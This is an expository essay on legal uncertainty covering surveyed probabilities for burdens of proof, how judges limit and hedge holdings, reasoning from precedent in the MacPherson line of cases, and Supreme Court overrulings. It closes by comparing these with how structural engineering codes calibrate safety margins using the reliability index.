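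Judge Jack Weinstein published some of those numbers in *United States v. Fatico* (1978), a decision of the federal trial court for the Eastern District of New York. Prosecutors wanted a longer sentence for Daniel Fatico in a hijacking case, alleging that he belonged to the Gambino crime family. Weinstein included a survey of ten judges in his district. All ten put a preponderance of the evidence at 51% or just over 50%. Nine gave figures for proof beyond a reasonable doubt, ranging from 76% to 95%. A judge who convicted at 76% would accept almost a one-in-four chance that the defendant was innocent, compared with one in 20 at 95%.

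The judges agreed no better on "clear, unequivocal and convincing evidence", a standard meant to fall just short of the criminal one. Their figures ranged from 65% to 90%. One judge set it at 90% but set proof beyond a reasonable doubt at only 85%, although the law treats the second standard as the higher one.

Seven government agents, relying on 17 informants, had testified that Fatico was a member. Weinstein then put the probability at 80% or more, which met the intermediate burden of proof that he thought might be about 80%. He would have preferred proof beyond a reasonable doubt, which he put at about 95%, but he doubted that the appeals court would accept so high a burden at sentencing. Because he gave figures, readers can see that his finding might not have met the standard he preferred. He expected the finding to add about five years to Fatico's time in prison.

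Larger surveys have found much the same spread. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) reports questionnaire answers from 124 judges, nearly all from state trial courts, collected at training conferences between 2007 and 2012. It compares these answers with those from two earlier surveys, in Simon and Mahan's *Quantifying Burdens of Proof* (1971) and McCauliff's *Burdens of Proof* (1982).

| Standard | Typical use | Average | Standard deviation | Average in earlier surveys |
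|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | Brief police stop | 42% | 22.5 points | 31% (McCauliff) |
| Probable cause | Arrest or search | 50% | 16.6 points | 46% (McCauliff) |
| Preponderance | Most civil cases | 54% | 5.4 points | 61% (Simon and Mahan), 56% (McCauliff) |
| Substantial probability | Detention before trial | 55% | 17.6 points | None given |
| Clear and convincing | Ending parental rights | 73% | 10.6 points | None given |
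| Beyond a reasonable doubt | Criminal conviction | 90% | 7.0 points | 89% (Simon and Mahan), 90% (McCauliff) |

The average probability that judges equate with proof beyond a reasonable doubt has barely changed in forty years, but individual judges still disagree. They disagree most about the three standards that judges apply without juries. If the answers for reasonable suspicion followed a bell curve, about a third of the judges would have put it below 20% or above 65%. Two judges could then disagree about whether the same police stop was lawful. The 124 judges were not a random sample, so the exact figures deserve less weight than the wide spread.

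In a 2004 robbery case, *In re As.H.*, the only evidence against a juvenile was a victim who rated her certainty at "seven or eight" out of ten. The District of Columbia Court of Appeals reversed the finding of guilt by two votes to one, citing Simon and Mahan's finding that judges require more than 70% or 80% certainty to find guilt. The dissenting judge called the attempt to quantify reasonable doubt "a search for fool's gold". The majority's comparison has a gap, because a witness's rating gives the probability of guilt only if she is well calibrated. A witness who feels 75% sure might be right 90% of the time or 50%.

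Judges have a rule for handling doubt about the facts: the party that carries the burden of proof loses if it fails to meet it. Cox (2025) points out in *Super-Dicta* that no such rule exists for doubt about the law. A judge who is evenly torn over what the law requires still has to choose, but can often choose how much to decide.

### How judges limit what they decide

Lawyers divide an opinion into its holding, which binds later courts, and dicta, which do not. Tyler (2020), in *The Adjudicative Model of Precedent*, explains that in most courts a statement counts as a holding only if the outcome depended on it. Several state courts and one federal appeals court treat any express ruling on an issue in the case as a holding. Under the usual definition, judges can offer a view on a related question without binding later courts.

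Courts can also limit a holding to certain cases. Weinstein held in *Fatico* that prosecutors needed clear, unequivocal and convincing evidence of membership in organised crime when that finding would lead to a much longer sentence. He added that he was not setting this burden for every disputed fact at sentencing. For a dispute over how much money a defendant had given an estranged wife, for example, a rough judgement of what was more likely would usually be enough.

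He also left open whether his rule came from the Constitution's guarantee of due process or merely from judges' responsibility for running their own courts well, writing that he need not determine which. The difference could matter later, because Congress can change a rule of court management but not a constitutional one. Later lawyers can tell from such a statement exactly what the court has not settled, but not whether the judge found the question hard or simply had no need to answer it.

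When a party must win two points to succeed, judges can assume the first in that party's favour and rule against the party on the second. In *Reed v. Lepage Bakeries* (2001), a disability case, a federal appeals court assumed that an employee had properly asked for permission to walk away from conflicts with her supervisors. The court still rejected this part of her case because nobody had stopped her from walking away from the meeting in question. Suppose the judges were 60% sure that she had never made a proper request and 95% sure that nobody had stopped her. Resting the decision on the second point would have reduced the chance that their stated reason was wrong from 40% to 5%.

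An appellate court can also affirm on other grounds, keeping the result but replacing the reasoning. In *United States v. Duardi*, a Missouri trial judge rejected as "untenable" the government's view that it could prove new criminal charges at sentencing by a mere preponderance of the evidence. The appeals court affirmed on other grounds, so its ruling lent no support to the judge's argument. METR made the same distinction in May 2026, when it accepted Anthropic's risk rating but not the argument for it. By convention, a lawyer who cites such a case must disclose the change of grounds, as Weinstein did when he cited *Duardi* in *Fatico*.

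On appeal, the Second Circuit upheld the sentence in *Fatico*, "by no means, however, endorsing all the rules of the district court" (*U.S. v. Fatico*). The qualification didn't keep Fatico out of prison, but it showed other trial judges in the region that they shouldn't treat Weinstein's whole opinion as approved.

### How judges record disagreement and doubt

Appellate judges decide cases in groups, and those who disagree can publish their own opinions. A concurring judge votes for the result but adds to the majority's reasons or rejects them. A dissenting judge votes against the result. Separate opinions are common at the Supreme Court. In the 2004 term, the justices wrote 203 full opinions, of which 61 were concurrences and 63 were dissents (Czarnezki, 2006, *The Dubitante Opinion*).

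Dissenting judges put the best case against a ruling in the same published record, where future lawyers will find it. But the vote is a poor measure of confidence, because nine justices who are each 55% sure of the same answer produce a unanimous decision, while nine who are all certain can split five to four.

Judges who doubt a ruling but aren't prepared to oppose it can vote *dubitante*, Latin for "doubting", though they rarely do. Henry Friendly, a federal appeals judge, did so in a 1975 case about damages after an air crash. His intuition was that Connecticut's highest court would not have upheld the award, but he could not prove it, so he went along with his colleagues "with the gravest doubts". Czarnezki found only 626 American opinions that used the word. Twelve came from the Supreme Court, and only four of those used it to describe a justice's own position.

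In the most informative of these opinions, judges explain why they are unsure. Above the Law, a legal news site, quotes a 2012 opinion by Stephen Dillard, a judge on Georgia's Court of Appeals. He could not say with confidence that his colleagues were wrong, but Georgia's constitution required a decision that day, and he had not had time to study the case enough to be highly confident. Readers can therefore tell that more study might change the answer. Richard Cudahy told readers far less in his 2015 concurrence to an opinion by Posner. He wrote only that he agreed, "unfortunately", and that the opinion needed "a large 'MAYBE'" stamped on it.

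Judge Jeffrey Sutton, of the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit, used a *dubitante* ("doubting") opinion to separate his duty to follow earlier decisions from his own reading of the statute. According to the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *A Potential First for the Sixth Circuit*, he wrote the lead opinion affirming a man's conviction for posting a threatening music video about a judge. He then wrote the *dubitante* opinion, arguing that the decisions he had just followed had probably misread the statute.

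A judge with 42 years' experience criticized the practice in the Daily Journal's *To Doubt or Not to Doubt*, writing that he had never come across it, that it scared him, and that judges who took it to extremes could undermine the whole system. Czarnezki raises the more practical problem that lower courts may not know whether a majority supports the reasoning if a doubting judge casts the deciding vote. He would count that vote in full for the majority, but a Florida Supreme Court opinion suggests that a doubting judge may be neither agreeing nor disagreeing.

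### Why do opinions sound so certain?

Most opinions contain no such admission. *Judicial Overstating* (Simon and Scurich, 2013) reports that American appellate opinions usually give many reasons for the result and present it as certain and inevitable. *The Rhetoric of Constitutional Absolutism* (Berger, 2015) finds the same habit in the Supreme Court's constitutional opinions, even though constitutional law is famously hard to predict.

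Simon and Scurich considered two explanations. The first comes from psychological research on what they call the coherence effect. A judge may start with two sets of arguments that seem about equally strong. As the judge works towards a decision, one side's arguments come to seem stronger and the other's weaker, until the case no longer looks close. The judge then writes a confident opinion in good faith. If this is right, asking judges to be more honest about their doubts would achieve little, because much of the doubt has gone by the time they write.

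The other explanation is that judges overstate on purpose, because they think the public will respect a court more if it sounds sure. Simon and Scurich tested this belief by asking lay people to evaluate judges and their decisions. One-sided, overstated reasons didn't improve the ratings, and people thought better of judges who admitted that both sides had a point. But *Effect of Expert Legal Commentary on Lay Judgments*, a follow-up by the same researchers, notes that in their 2011 experiment people's ratings depended heavily on whether they liked the outcome, whichever of four styles of reasoning they read, so a change of tone would probably win over few people who disliked the result.

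Simon and Scurich concluded that overstatement is best understood as a product of how judges think, not as a means of persuasion. Their experiment only partly supports this. It is evidence that overstatement fails to impress the public, but judges may still believe that it works. Posner thought that judges did want to persuade. He wrote that they tend not to be candid about how they decide cases, and that they claim only to apply the law because they want to deflect criticism and reassure the other branches of government that they are not legislating. Both explanations can be true, of different judges or of the same judge.

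Cox adds a third explanation, that even a judge who isn't deceiving herself or trying to impress anyone has reason to sound surer than she is. Suppose a judge thinks it equally likely that a defendant's copying was infringement or fair use, which is lawful. She could rationally decide by flipping a coin, but she couldn't write in her opinion that the question was a tie and a coin settled it, because that is a wrong reason under every theory of law she takes seriously. Writing it would also distort the law, since the rule in the next case would seem to depend on how unsure the first judge had been. Cox argues that the same problem arises with more sophisticated ways of handling legal doubt, and concludes that a "rational, epistemically humble judge will issue arrogant opinions". If so, readers can learn almost nothing about a judge's confidence from how confident the opinion sounds.

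### Does confident language help lower courts?

The main argument for confident opinions is that other judges have to apply them. A trial judge with a crowded docket needs to know what the rule is, and if a higher court hedges, lower courts may interpret its decisions in different ways.

Corley and Wedeking (2014), in *The (Dis)Advantage of Certainty*, looked for this effect in the federal courts. They took a random sample of 110 Supreme Court decisions from the 1976 to 1986 terms and found 2,772 appeals-court decisions through 2005 that interpreted them. According to a commercial citation service's existing classifications, the appeals court followed the Supreme Court decision in 62% of cases, criticised, limited or otherwise declined to follow it in 25%, and treated it neutrally in the rest.

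Corley and Wedeking measured certainty with a program that counts words from a list of 83, including "always", "never", "clearly" and "must". These words made up 0.61% to 2.34% of each opinion, and 1.25% on average. The researchers then estimated how the treatment of a decision varied with this percentage, controlling for the decision's age, length and complexity, whether the vote was unanimous, the political distance between the two courts, and other factors.

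Appeals courts were more likely to follow opinions with more of these words. An increase of one standard deviation, or about one extra word per page, was associated with a rise in the chance of positive treatment from 63.4% to 66.2% and a fall in the chance of negative treatment from 25.1% to 21.8%. The chance of positive treatment was 57.1% for the least certain opinion in the sample and 71.6% for the most certain. Ordinary changes in other features mattered as much or more. A unanimous vote was associated with a rise of 4.7 percentage points, and being 15 years old instead of eight with a rise of 7.4 points.

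The link may not be causal. Justices may write more firmly when the law is clearer, and lower courts would find clear law easier to follow however the justices phrased it. The words on the list also don't always express confidence. "Must" can simply give a command, and a program that counts every "certain" will include "certain documents". Part of the effect may therefore come from clear instructions, which a court could give while admitting that the question was close.

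Even if confident wording does make lower courts comply, they would comply with mistaken rulings as readily as with sound ones. Corley and Wedeking took no position on whether more compliance is good for the law, and they warned that the signal would lose its value if justices always sounded highly certain. Cox cites James Macleod's 2019 article *Reporting Certainty* for the opposing argument that when judges admit a question was hard, later judges can tell which parts of the law are settled and which remain open, and can better correct mistakes.

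## When does an old case govern a new one?

A judge who finds an earlier decision on a similar dispute has to work out whether it applies to the new dispute. If it does, it is a precedent, a reason to decide the new dispute the same way. In common-law systems, such as those of England and the United States, judges often have to follow a precedent even if they think the earlier court was wrong.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* distinguishes two kinds of authority that a past decision can have. A decision has theoretical authority if there are good reasons to think the judges got the law right, perhaps because they were experts or had plenty of time. It has practical authority if it partly determines what the law is. An engineer who cites an earlier bridge, or an AI developer who cites an earlier model's record, can claim only theoretical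 authority. Precedents in common-law courts also have practical authority, which makes agreement among judges harder to interpret. If ten trial judges apply a rule from the court above them, their agreement is no evidence that the rule is right, because they were required to apply it.

### Which decisions bind, and which part of them?

Whether a precedent is binding depends mainly on which court set it. Lower courts must follow the courts above them. Most appellate courts must also follow their own past decisions unless they overrule them, which they usually do only if the mistake is plain. A court may be persuaded by decisions from other jurisdictions but doesn't have to follow them. In 1932, for example, Britain's highest court considered the claim of a woman who said she had fallen ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle that contained a decomposing snail. Lord Macmillan drew on two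 New York decisions, *Thomas v. Winchester* and *MacPherson v. Buick*, although neither bound a British court.

Only the holding of a binding decision, also called the *ratio decidendi* or reason for the decision, binds later courts. Later judges usually have to work out the holding themselves, and they can describe the facts narrowly or broadly. The ginger beer could be described as a drink, something people consume, an article for human use, or a thing that could injure someone if carelessly made. With a broader description, the decision governs more new cases.

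Judges can distinguish a precedent, which means declining to follow it because the new case differs in a way that matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a trustee who wrongly gives away property held for someone else. A court rules that the recipient, who paid nothing, must return it. In a later case, the recipient also paid nothing but has used the property as security for a loan. The second court may let this recipient keep the property, even though the first court's rule seems to cover the case.

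Distinguishing has two formal limits. The new rule must keep all the old rule's conditions and add at least one more, and it must still give the original result on the original facts. The second court can therefore make an exception for recipients who relied on the gift, but it can't decide that recipients who paid nothing may always keep the property. That would require overruling the first decision, which many courts have no power to do.

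### From mislabelled poison to motor cars

Edward Levi's *An Introduction to Legal Reasoning* (1949) explains this process through a line of New York cases. The courts had to decide whether a careless manufacturer owed anything to an injured person who had not bought the product directly from it.

The starting point was the English case *Winterbottom v. Wright* (1842), in which a mail-coach driver sued the contractor responsible for maintaining the coach. The driver lost because the contractor's agreement was with the Postmaster General, not with him. Lawyers use the term "privity" for this requirement of a direct contract. *One Step Forward Two Steps Back* (2026) describes how New York's courts adopted the requirement and then abandoned it.

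The first large exception was *Thomas v. Winchester* (1852). A medicine dealer had put belladonna, a poison, in a jar labelled as dandelion extract. The jar passed through two druggists before Mary Thomas took some of the belladonna and became seriously ill. New York's highest court held the dealer liable because the false label had put human life in imminent danger. The court said that the maker of a badly built wagon, by contrast, would owe nothing to a stranger hurt when it overturned.

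Later judges had to decide whether a product was more like the poison or the wagon. In *Loop v. Litchfield* (1870), the flywheel of a circular saw burst and killed a man who was not its original buyer. The court ruled for the manufacturer, reasoning that an iron wheel was not a dangerous thing like poison, gunpowder or a loaded gun. In *Losee v. Clute* (1873), a steam boiler exploded and damaged a neighbour's buildings, and its manufacturer also won.

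The category began to widen with *Devlin v. Smith* (1882). A contractor had built a 90-foot scaffold for a painter, and one of the painter's workmen died when it gave way. The court held the contractor liable, although a scaffold, unlike a gun, is dangerous only if built badly. The same is true of a wagon. In 1908 and 1909 the court extended liability to an exploding bottle of carbonated water and an exploding coffee urn. By then a coffee urn counted as "inherently dangerous" but a steam boiler did not, and the phrase no longer explained the court's decisions.

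The car in *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* collapsed because the spokes of one wheel crumbled. Buick had bought the wheel from another manufacturer, and there was evidence that a reasonable inspection would have revealed the defective wood (Cardozo, 1916). Donald MacPherson had bought the car from a dealer, so he had no contract with Buick. Buick's lawyer argued in the New York Court of Appeals that a car was not an inherently dangerous article.

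Benjamin Cardozo, writing for the court in *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co*, made the argument irrelevant. He counted a product as dangerous if it was "reasonably certain to place life and limb in peril when negligently made". If the manufacturer also knew that people other than the buyer would use the product without testing it again, the manufacturer had a duty to make it carefully. This turned the exception for poisons into a general rule about carelessness, which covered the wagon that the 1852 court had used as its example of a product whose maker would not be liable.

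Cardozo distinguished the saw and boiler cases rather than overruling them. He pointed out that the saw's buyer had known about the flaw and that the boiler's buyer had tested it. He also cited lower-court rulings about an elevator and a defective rope as evidence of which way judicial thinking was moving, though he wrote that his court didn't have to approve or disapprove of them.

Levi saw three stages in such a history. Judges build up a concept by comparing cases, then for a time they decide whether new cases fall under it, and finally they drop it when the results no longer fit. The stages are easier to see afterwards than at the time. In 1915 the federal appeals court for New York, the Second Circuit, considered another car with a broken wheel and much the same precedents, and ruled for the manufacturer, Cadillac. It changed its answer in 1919, after *MacPherson*, so the earlier cases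 had evidently not forced either result.

### How much does a precedent settle?

The philosopher John Horty has tried to state exactly how far a past decision limits a later one. In his reason model, as *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) sets it out, the facts of a case are a list of factors, each favouring one side. The court's reason is the set of factors on the winning side that it considered sufficient to outweigh everything on the losing side. If R is that reason and L is the set of losing factors, the decision establishes a ranking:

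R > L

A new case must be decided the same way as the precedent if it contains every factor in R and no opposing factor outside L, because it is then at least as strong for the winning side as the precedent was.

The boiler case, as Cardozo read it, has two factors. The boiler was dangerous if badly made (D), which favoured the neighbour, and the buyer had tested it (T), which favoured the manufacturer. The manufacturer won because of the test, so T outranks D. The table shows what this ranking implies for four later cases.

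| Factors in the new case | Must the manufacturer win? |
|---|---|
| Danger and a test by the buyer | Yes, since nothing relevant has changed |
| Danger, a test and a clear warning to users | Yes, since the warning makes its case stronger |
| Danger but no test | No, since the reason for the earlier result is missing |
| Danger, a test and a flaw the manufacturer hid | No, since the hidden flaw is a new factor on the other side |

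The third row is roughly *MacPherson*. In the fourth, the court is free to rule either way, but its choice will limit later courts. If it holds the manufacturer liable because of the hidden flaw, later courts must rank a hidden flaw above a test.

The reason a court gives affects which later cases its decision governs. Suppose the boiler's manufacturer had also given a clear warning, but the court relied on the test alone. Under the reason model, a later manufacturer whose buyer tested the product would win even without a warning. Horty's other version, the result model, treats all the factors that favored the winner as part of the reason. The later manufacturer's case would then be weaker than the precedent because it lacks the warning, and the court could rule either way.

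Both versions assume that existing decisions are consistent, but real ones often conflict. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives an example in which one precedent requires a ruling for the plaintiff and another for the defendant. Judges facing such a conflict need to know which court ranks higher and which decision came later, so this paper and a related one, *When Precedents Clash* (2024), add courts and dates to the model.

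### Can an analogy constrain anyone?

Larry Alexander and Emily Sherwin argued in *Demystifying Legal Reasoning* (2008) that comparing cases does not constrain judges unless a rule specifies what to compare. Any two cases are alike and different in countless ways. A coffee urn is like a boiler because both hold hot water under pressure, and unlike one because it stands in a restaurant. Somebody has to decide which of these facts matters, and a general statement of which facts matter is a rule. Without a rule, Alexander and Sherwin think, a judge who claims to reason by analogy is following an intuition about who should win. They conclude that a precedent constrains judges only if it lays down a rule that judges will apply even when they dislike the result.

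The New York cases partly support this view. Cardozo could set aside the boiler case because he chose to emphasise the buyer's test. A judge who wanted Buick to win could have emphasised that the boiler, like the car, was an ordinary machine that was safe when properly made.

Defenders of analogy reply that the rule-based account fits badly with what courts do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, judges rarely state their holding in a fixed form, and even when they do, the exact words don't bind later courts. A judge who could only apply rules would also have no obvious right to add exceptions, yet courts that can't overrule a precedent routinely distinguish it. Stevens (2016), in *Reasoning by Precedent*, rejected rule-based theories as untenable.

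Horty's model answers the sceptics more directly, because in it precedent constrains judges without a fixed rule. Once judges accept the two factors and the earlier ranking, they can't make the manufacturer pay in the first row of the table. But the model takes the list of factors as given, and the sceptics' complaint is about who writes the list. The reply is strongest in settled areas of law, where lawyers already agree on the factors. In a trade secret dispute, for example, everyone expects the court to ask whether the owner had disclosed the secret and whether a competitor could have worked it out from the product. A judge who relies on a new factor there has to defend it in a published opinion. For a new kind of product or technology, there may be no agreed list, and precedent then limits the judge much less.

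### When courts copy one another

Persuasive precedents create a different problem, because a court that defers to earlier courts may add nothing to what they knew. Economists call this an informational cascade. Suppose 11 appeals courts take up the same yes-or-no question in turn. Each court's own study points to the right answer 70% of the time, and each can see how the earlier courts ruled but not why. If the first two courts agree, a third court whose own study points the other way should still join them, since two opinions outweigh one. Because the third court would have ruled the same way whatever it had found, the fourth learns nothing from its ruling and joins too.

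All 11 courts then agree, but only the first two have contributed any information. If the two answers seemed equally likely at the start, the chance that the unanimous answer is right is about 84%. If all 11 had reached it independently, the chance would be above 99.9%. Andrew Daughety and Jennifer Reinganum showed in *Stampede to Judgment* (1999) how appeals courts could fall into this pattern.

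Real courts publish their reasons, so a later court can find the mistake in an earlier opinion and avoid repeating it. This protection is weaker if opinions sound equally certain whether or not the judges had doubts. The 99.9% figure is also too optimistic, because judges with similar training tend to make some of the same mistakes.

The possibility of appellate review gives trial judges another reason not to write exactly what they think. Hinkle, Martin and colleagues (2012), in *A Positive Theory and Empirical Analysis of Strategic Word Choice*, studied American federal trial court opinions from between 1998 and 2001. They expected judges whose politics differed from the reviewing court's to hedge more, to protect their rulings from reversal, and found that certain kinds of wording did become more common as the political distance grew. They also describe earlier research in which judges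 at odds with the court above them tended to rest decisions on facts, which makes the decisions harder to reverse but weaker as precedent. A higher court may therefore learn less about the judges' views of the law from such opinions than it seems to.

The American federal system has a partial remedy. Its regional appeals courts don't bind one another, and the Supreme Court often waits for several of them to rule on a new question before taking it up. Lawyers call this percolation. In *United States v. Mendoza* (1984), the Supreme Court refused to let a private party hold the federal government to a legal ruling from a case the government had lost against someone else. One reason was that the first court to decide a question would otherwise settle it for everyone, and the justices would lose the benefit of hearing from several appeals courts.

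Percolation works only if the later courts think for themselves. Disagreement among them shows that at least one did not simply copy the rest, but when they all agree, the Supreme Court has to read the opinions closely to tell whether they reached the same answer independently or followed one another.

Waiting also has drawbacks. While the question is open, the same federal statute can mean different things in neighbouring states, and someone may stay in prison for conduct that is lawful across the state line. Companies can sometimes choose to sue where the law suits them. Michael Coenen and Seth Davis argued in *Percolation's Value* (2021) that the Supreme Court gains less from percolation than its defenders think. Their argument is strongest where a wrong answer does serious harm each year and the later courts mostly repeat the first. Percolation is easier to defend where the stakes are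 modest and the courts see the rule applied in different circumstances.

### When does the Supreme Court overrule itself?

The Supreme Court sometimes takes over a case before the appeals court has decided it, as it did in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). President Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a regulatory agency, without any of the causes that the statute required. A 1935 precedent, *Humphrey's Executor*, had upheld that requirement.

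*Humphrey's Executor* itself distinguished an earlier case, a 1926 ruling that presidents could dismiss executive officers at will. In 1935 the Court held that the FTC was different because its work was not really executive. Later justices narrowed this exception. In 1988 the Court accepted that the FTC's powers had been at least partly executive all along, and in 2010 and 2020 it refused to extend the exception to other kinds of agency. On 29 June 2026 it overruled what remained of the exception, by six votes to three.

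The majority weighed four factors: the quality of the precedent's reasoning, its consistency with other cases, whether courts could apply it in practice, and how far people had relied on it. On the third factor, it listed several incompatible readings by judges and lawyers. Some thought the precedent protected all agencies run by a group of commissioners, while others thought it protected only those with members from both parties or only those that closely resembled the FTC of 1935. Percolation is meant to supply useful information like this disagreement, although the Court cut the process short in this case.

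The next day, in *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Comm'n* (2026), the Court overruled a 2001 decision that allowed limits on what political parties spend in coordination with their candidates. It described the test differently, asking how badly wrong the precedent was, what its effects were, and whether anyone had legitimately relied on it. In both cases the majority found that every factor favoured overruling. Congress had designed agencies around the 1935 decision, and outside political groups had benefited from the 2001 one, but the majority ruled that neither kind of reliance counted.

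Factors that always point the same way may not restrain anyone much. Justice Kagan's dissent in the second case accused the majority of disregarding the principle of following precedent, and *A President Unbound*, a commentary on *Slaughter*, found that the Court had given that principle little weight, if any. The Congressional Research Service had already warned that overrulings are hard to predict, partly because the Court has never given a complete list of its factors or explained how it weighs them.

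The justices have a reason for treating constitutional precedents as weaker than others. The National Constitution Center's *A short list of overturned Supreme Court landmark decisions* quotes Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote in 1932 that in most matters settling the law is more important than settling it correctly. He made an exception for the Constitution because Congress can easily correct a misreading of a statute but can hardly ever correct a misreading of the Constitution.

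Explicit overrulings are still rare. Pew Research Center's *How often does the Supreme Court overturn its own decisions?* counted 236 rulings that overturned an earlier decision, or 0.8% of the 29,202 rulings in the Court's history up to its 2024 term. The two decisions of June 2026 bring the total to at least 238.

| Supreme Court terms | All rulings | Rulings that overturned an earlier one | Share |
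|---|---|---|---|
| 1925–1944 | 3,295 | 36 | 1.1% |
| 1945–1964 | 2,531 | 30 | 1.2% |
| 1965–1984 | 3,269 | 69 | 2.1% |
| 1985–2004 | 2,209 | 44 | 2.0% |
| 2005–2024 | 1,471 | 21 | 1.4% |

The Court may keep a decision it thinks was wrong, so these percentages are not error rates. Pew Research Center also counted a decision as overturned only if a majority had said so or used equivalent language, so *Humphrey's Executor* didn't count during the decades when the justices were narrowing it. The decisions the Court overturned in the 2005 to 2024 terms had stood for about 38 years on average, nearly twice as long as a typical justice serves.

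## How do structural codes turn uncertainty into margins?

Judges can follow a precedent without knowing how likely it is to be right. Structural engineers also rely on earlier practice, but they have converted much of it into numbers. Structural codes, the rules for designing buildings and bridges, set a margin for each part, which is how much stronger it must be than the load it is likely to carry. Engineers calculate most margins because most structures are too large and too individual to test, as Bruce Ellingwood explained in *Probability-Based Load Criteria for Structural Design*, a history published by NIST, the American standards agency.

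### One safety factor or several?

Each strength check in a structural code compares the load on a part, such as a beam or a bolt, with the part's resistance. The load is the force that the building's weight, its occupants and the weather impose on the part. The resistance is the largest load the part can carry, so the part fails if the load exceeds it.

Until the 1960s, codes separated load from strength with a single safety factor. An engineer might keep the stress in a steel beam below 60% of the stress at which steel yields, or starts to deform permanently, which gives a safety factor of 5/3. Ellingwood wrote that nobody knew what risk of failure that implied. The people who set the standard had chosen the figure using judgement based on experience.

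A single safety factor treats all loads as equally uncertain. Engineers can calculate the weight of a concrete roof quite closely, but they can't know how much snow will fall on it. If a heavy roof and a light one meet the same safety factor, the heavy one is less likely to fail, because more of its total load is predictable.

The method does worse still when one load offsets another. *NBS Special Publication 577* (Ellingwood et al., National Bureau of Standards, 1980) gives an example. The weight of a structure presses on its base with 400 pounds per square inch (psi), and the expected wind pulls one side upwards with 500 psi. The net pull is 100 psi and the material can resist 200, so the safety factor seems to be two. But if the wind load is only 20% higher than expected, it pulls with 600 psi, which raises the net pull to 200 psi and puts the structure at its limit. Engineers have blamed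 this weakness in the method for the collapse of cooling towers at Ferrybridge in England.

The modern method, load and resistance factor design, uses a separate factor for each source of uncertainty:

φR ≥ γ₁D + γ₂L

R is the nominal resistance, which engineers calculate from the code's formula for that kind of part. D is the dead load, the weight of the structure itself, and L is the live load from people and furniture. The resistance factor φ is normally below 1, and the load factors γ₁ and γ₂ are normally above 1. American codes use load factors of 1.2 for dead load and 1.6 for live load.

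Suppose a beam with a resistance factor of 0.9 has to carry 100 units of load. If 60 of them are dead load and 40 are live load, it needs a nominal resistance of (1.2 × 60 + 1.6 × 40) / 0.9, or 151. If only 20 are dead load, it needs 169. Under the old factor of 5/3, it would need 167 either way.

### The reliability index

To choose the factors, code writers use the reliability index, which compares the average margin with the uncertainty in it. If resistance and load are independent and each follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, the index is

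β = (μR − μQ) / √(σR² + σQ²)

Here μR and μQ are the mean resistance and mean load, and σR and σQ are their standard deviations. The denominator is the standard deviation of the margin, so β is the number of standard deviations between the mean margin and zero, where failure begins.

A steel rod might have a mean strength of 160 kilonewtons (kN) and carry a mean load of 100 kN. If the standard deviations are 20 and 15 kN, the margin averages 60 kN and has a standard deviation of √(400 + 225) = 25 kN. The index is 60/25 = 2.4, and the chance of failure is about 0.8%.

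Suppose the rods instead come from a less consistent supplier, and their strength has a standard deviation of 36 kN. The standard deviation of the margin rises to 39 kN, the index falls to 1.54, and the chance of failure rises to about 6%. Mean strength is still 1.6 times mean load, so an engineer who looked only at that ratio would miss a more than sevenfold increase in the chance of failure.

To restore the index to 2.4, the engineer needs an average margin of 2.4 × 39, or about 94 kN, and so a mean strength of about 194 kN. The poorer supply requires 34 kN of extra strength. If the standard deviation grew in proportion to the mean, as it might if the engineer ordered thicker rods, the mean would need to be about 229 kN.

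Engineers can also use the index to calculate separate factors for strength and load. *Revised load and resistance factors for the AASHTO LRFD Bridge Design Specifications* (Nowak and Iatsko, 2017) gives formulas for the most likely combination of strength and load at which a part would fail. For the first rod, the strength at that point is 160 − 2.4 × 400/25 = 121.6 kN, and the load is 100 + 2.4 × 225/25, also 121.6 kN. Dividing each by its mean gives a resistance factor of 0.76 and a load factor of 1.22. For the less consistent rod, strengthened to 194 kN, the factors are 0.59 and 1.14. The resistance factor changes most because the extra uncertainty is all in the strength. Published factors differ from these because engineers apply them to nominal values rather than means.

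Real checks involve more than two variables, many of which don't follow a bell curve. Ellingwood and his colleagues therefore used a more general version of the index. It is the shortest distance, in standard deviations, from average conditions to any combination of conditions that would cause failure.

### How did code writers choose a target?

The American code writers still had to decide how large the index should be, and they based it on designs that engineers already accepted. They called this calibration, meaning that they fitted a new rule to old ones, whereas forecasters use the word for comparing stated probabilities with results. *Practical Approach to Code Calibration* (Siu, Parimi and Lind, 1975) had already illustrated one such method on Canada's building code.

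Ellingwood's team first gathered statistics on loads and strengths. *Load and Resistance Factor Design*, a 1981 account by team member Galambos, shows how this worked for a two-span steel beam. Galambos multiplied three average ratios: tested to predicted strength (1.06, from 41 tests), actual to specified strength of the steel (1.05), and actual to listed dimensions (1.00). The typical beam was therefore about 11% stronger than its nominal value. He acknowledged that these figures involved some judgement.

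The team then calculated the index for many parts that met the codes of 1979.

| Part and main load | Index implied by accepted designs |
|---|---|
| Steel beam, occupants | 2.5 |
| Steel beam, snow | 2.9 |
| Concrete beam, occupants | 2.8 |
| Concrete beam, snow | 3.1 |
| Laminated timber beam, occupants | 2.2 to 2.6 |
| Brick wall, inspected during construction | 7.4 |
| The same wall, not inspected | 4.7 |
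| Steel beam, earthquake in Boston | 2.0 |
| Steel beam, earthquake in Los Angeles | 1.5 |

The team used this uneven record to choose targets of 3.0 for dead load with live load or snow, 2.5 when wind was included, and 1.75 for earthquakes. They searched for the load factors that came closest to these targets across common mixtures of load. They gave more weight to the mixtures they thought engineers met most often, although they had little data on how often each occurred.

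Their calculations supported a dead load factor of about 1.10, but they doubted that the profession would accept a figure that low, so they set it at 1.2.

Connections have traditionally had a larger margin than the members they join, because a stronger bolt costs little and a failed connection can be disastrous. Song, in *Topics in Structural Reliability*, gives reliability indices of about 3.0 for members and 4.5 for connections, calculated from simple beams that met the 1969 American steel code. The draft code that Galambos described aimed for roughly 3.0 and 4.0.

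The new method made margins more even. For the two-span beam, Galambos calculated an index of 5.6 under the older of two methods in the existing steel code and 3.5 under the draft. The older method required a beam weighing 62 pounds per foot instead of 50. In bridges, the old rules had often left too little margin. Nowak and Kaszyńska, in *Target Reliability for New, Existing and Historical Structures*, calculated indices for steel bridge girders in bending that ranged from 2.00 to 3.96 under the older American bridge code. Under its replacement, which has separate factors, the range was only 4.19 to 4.32.

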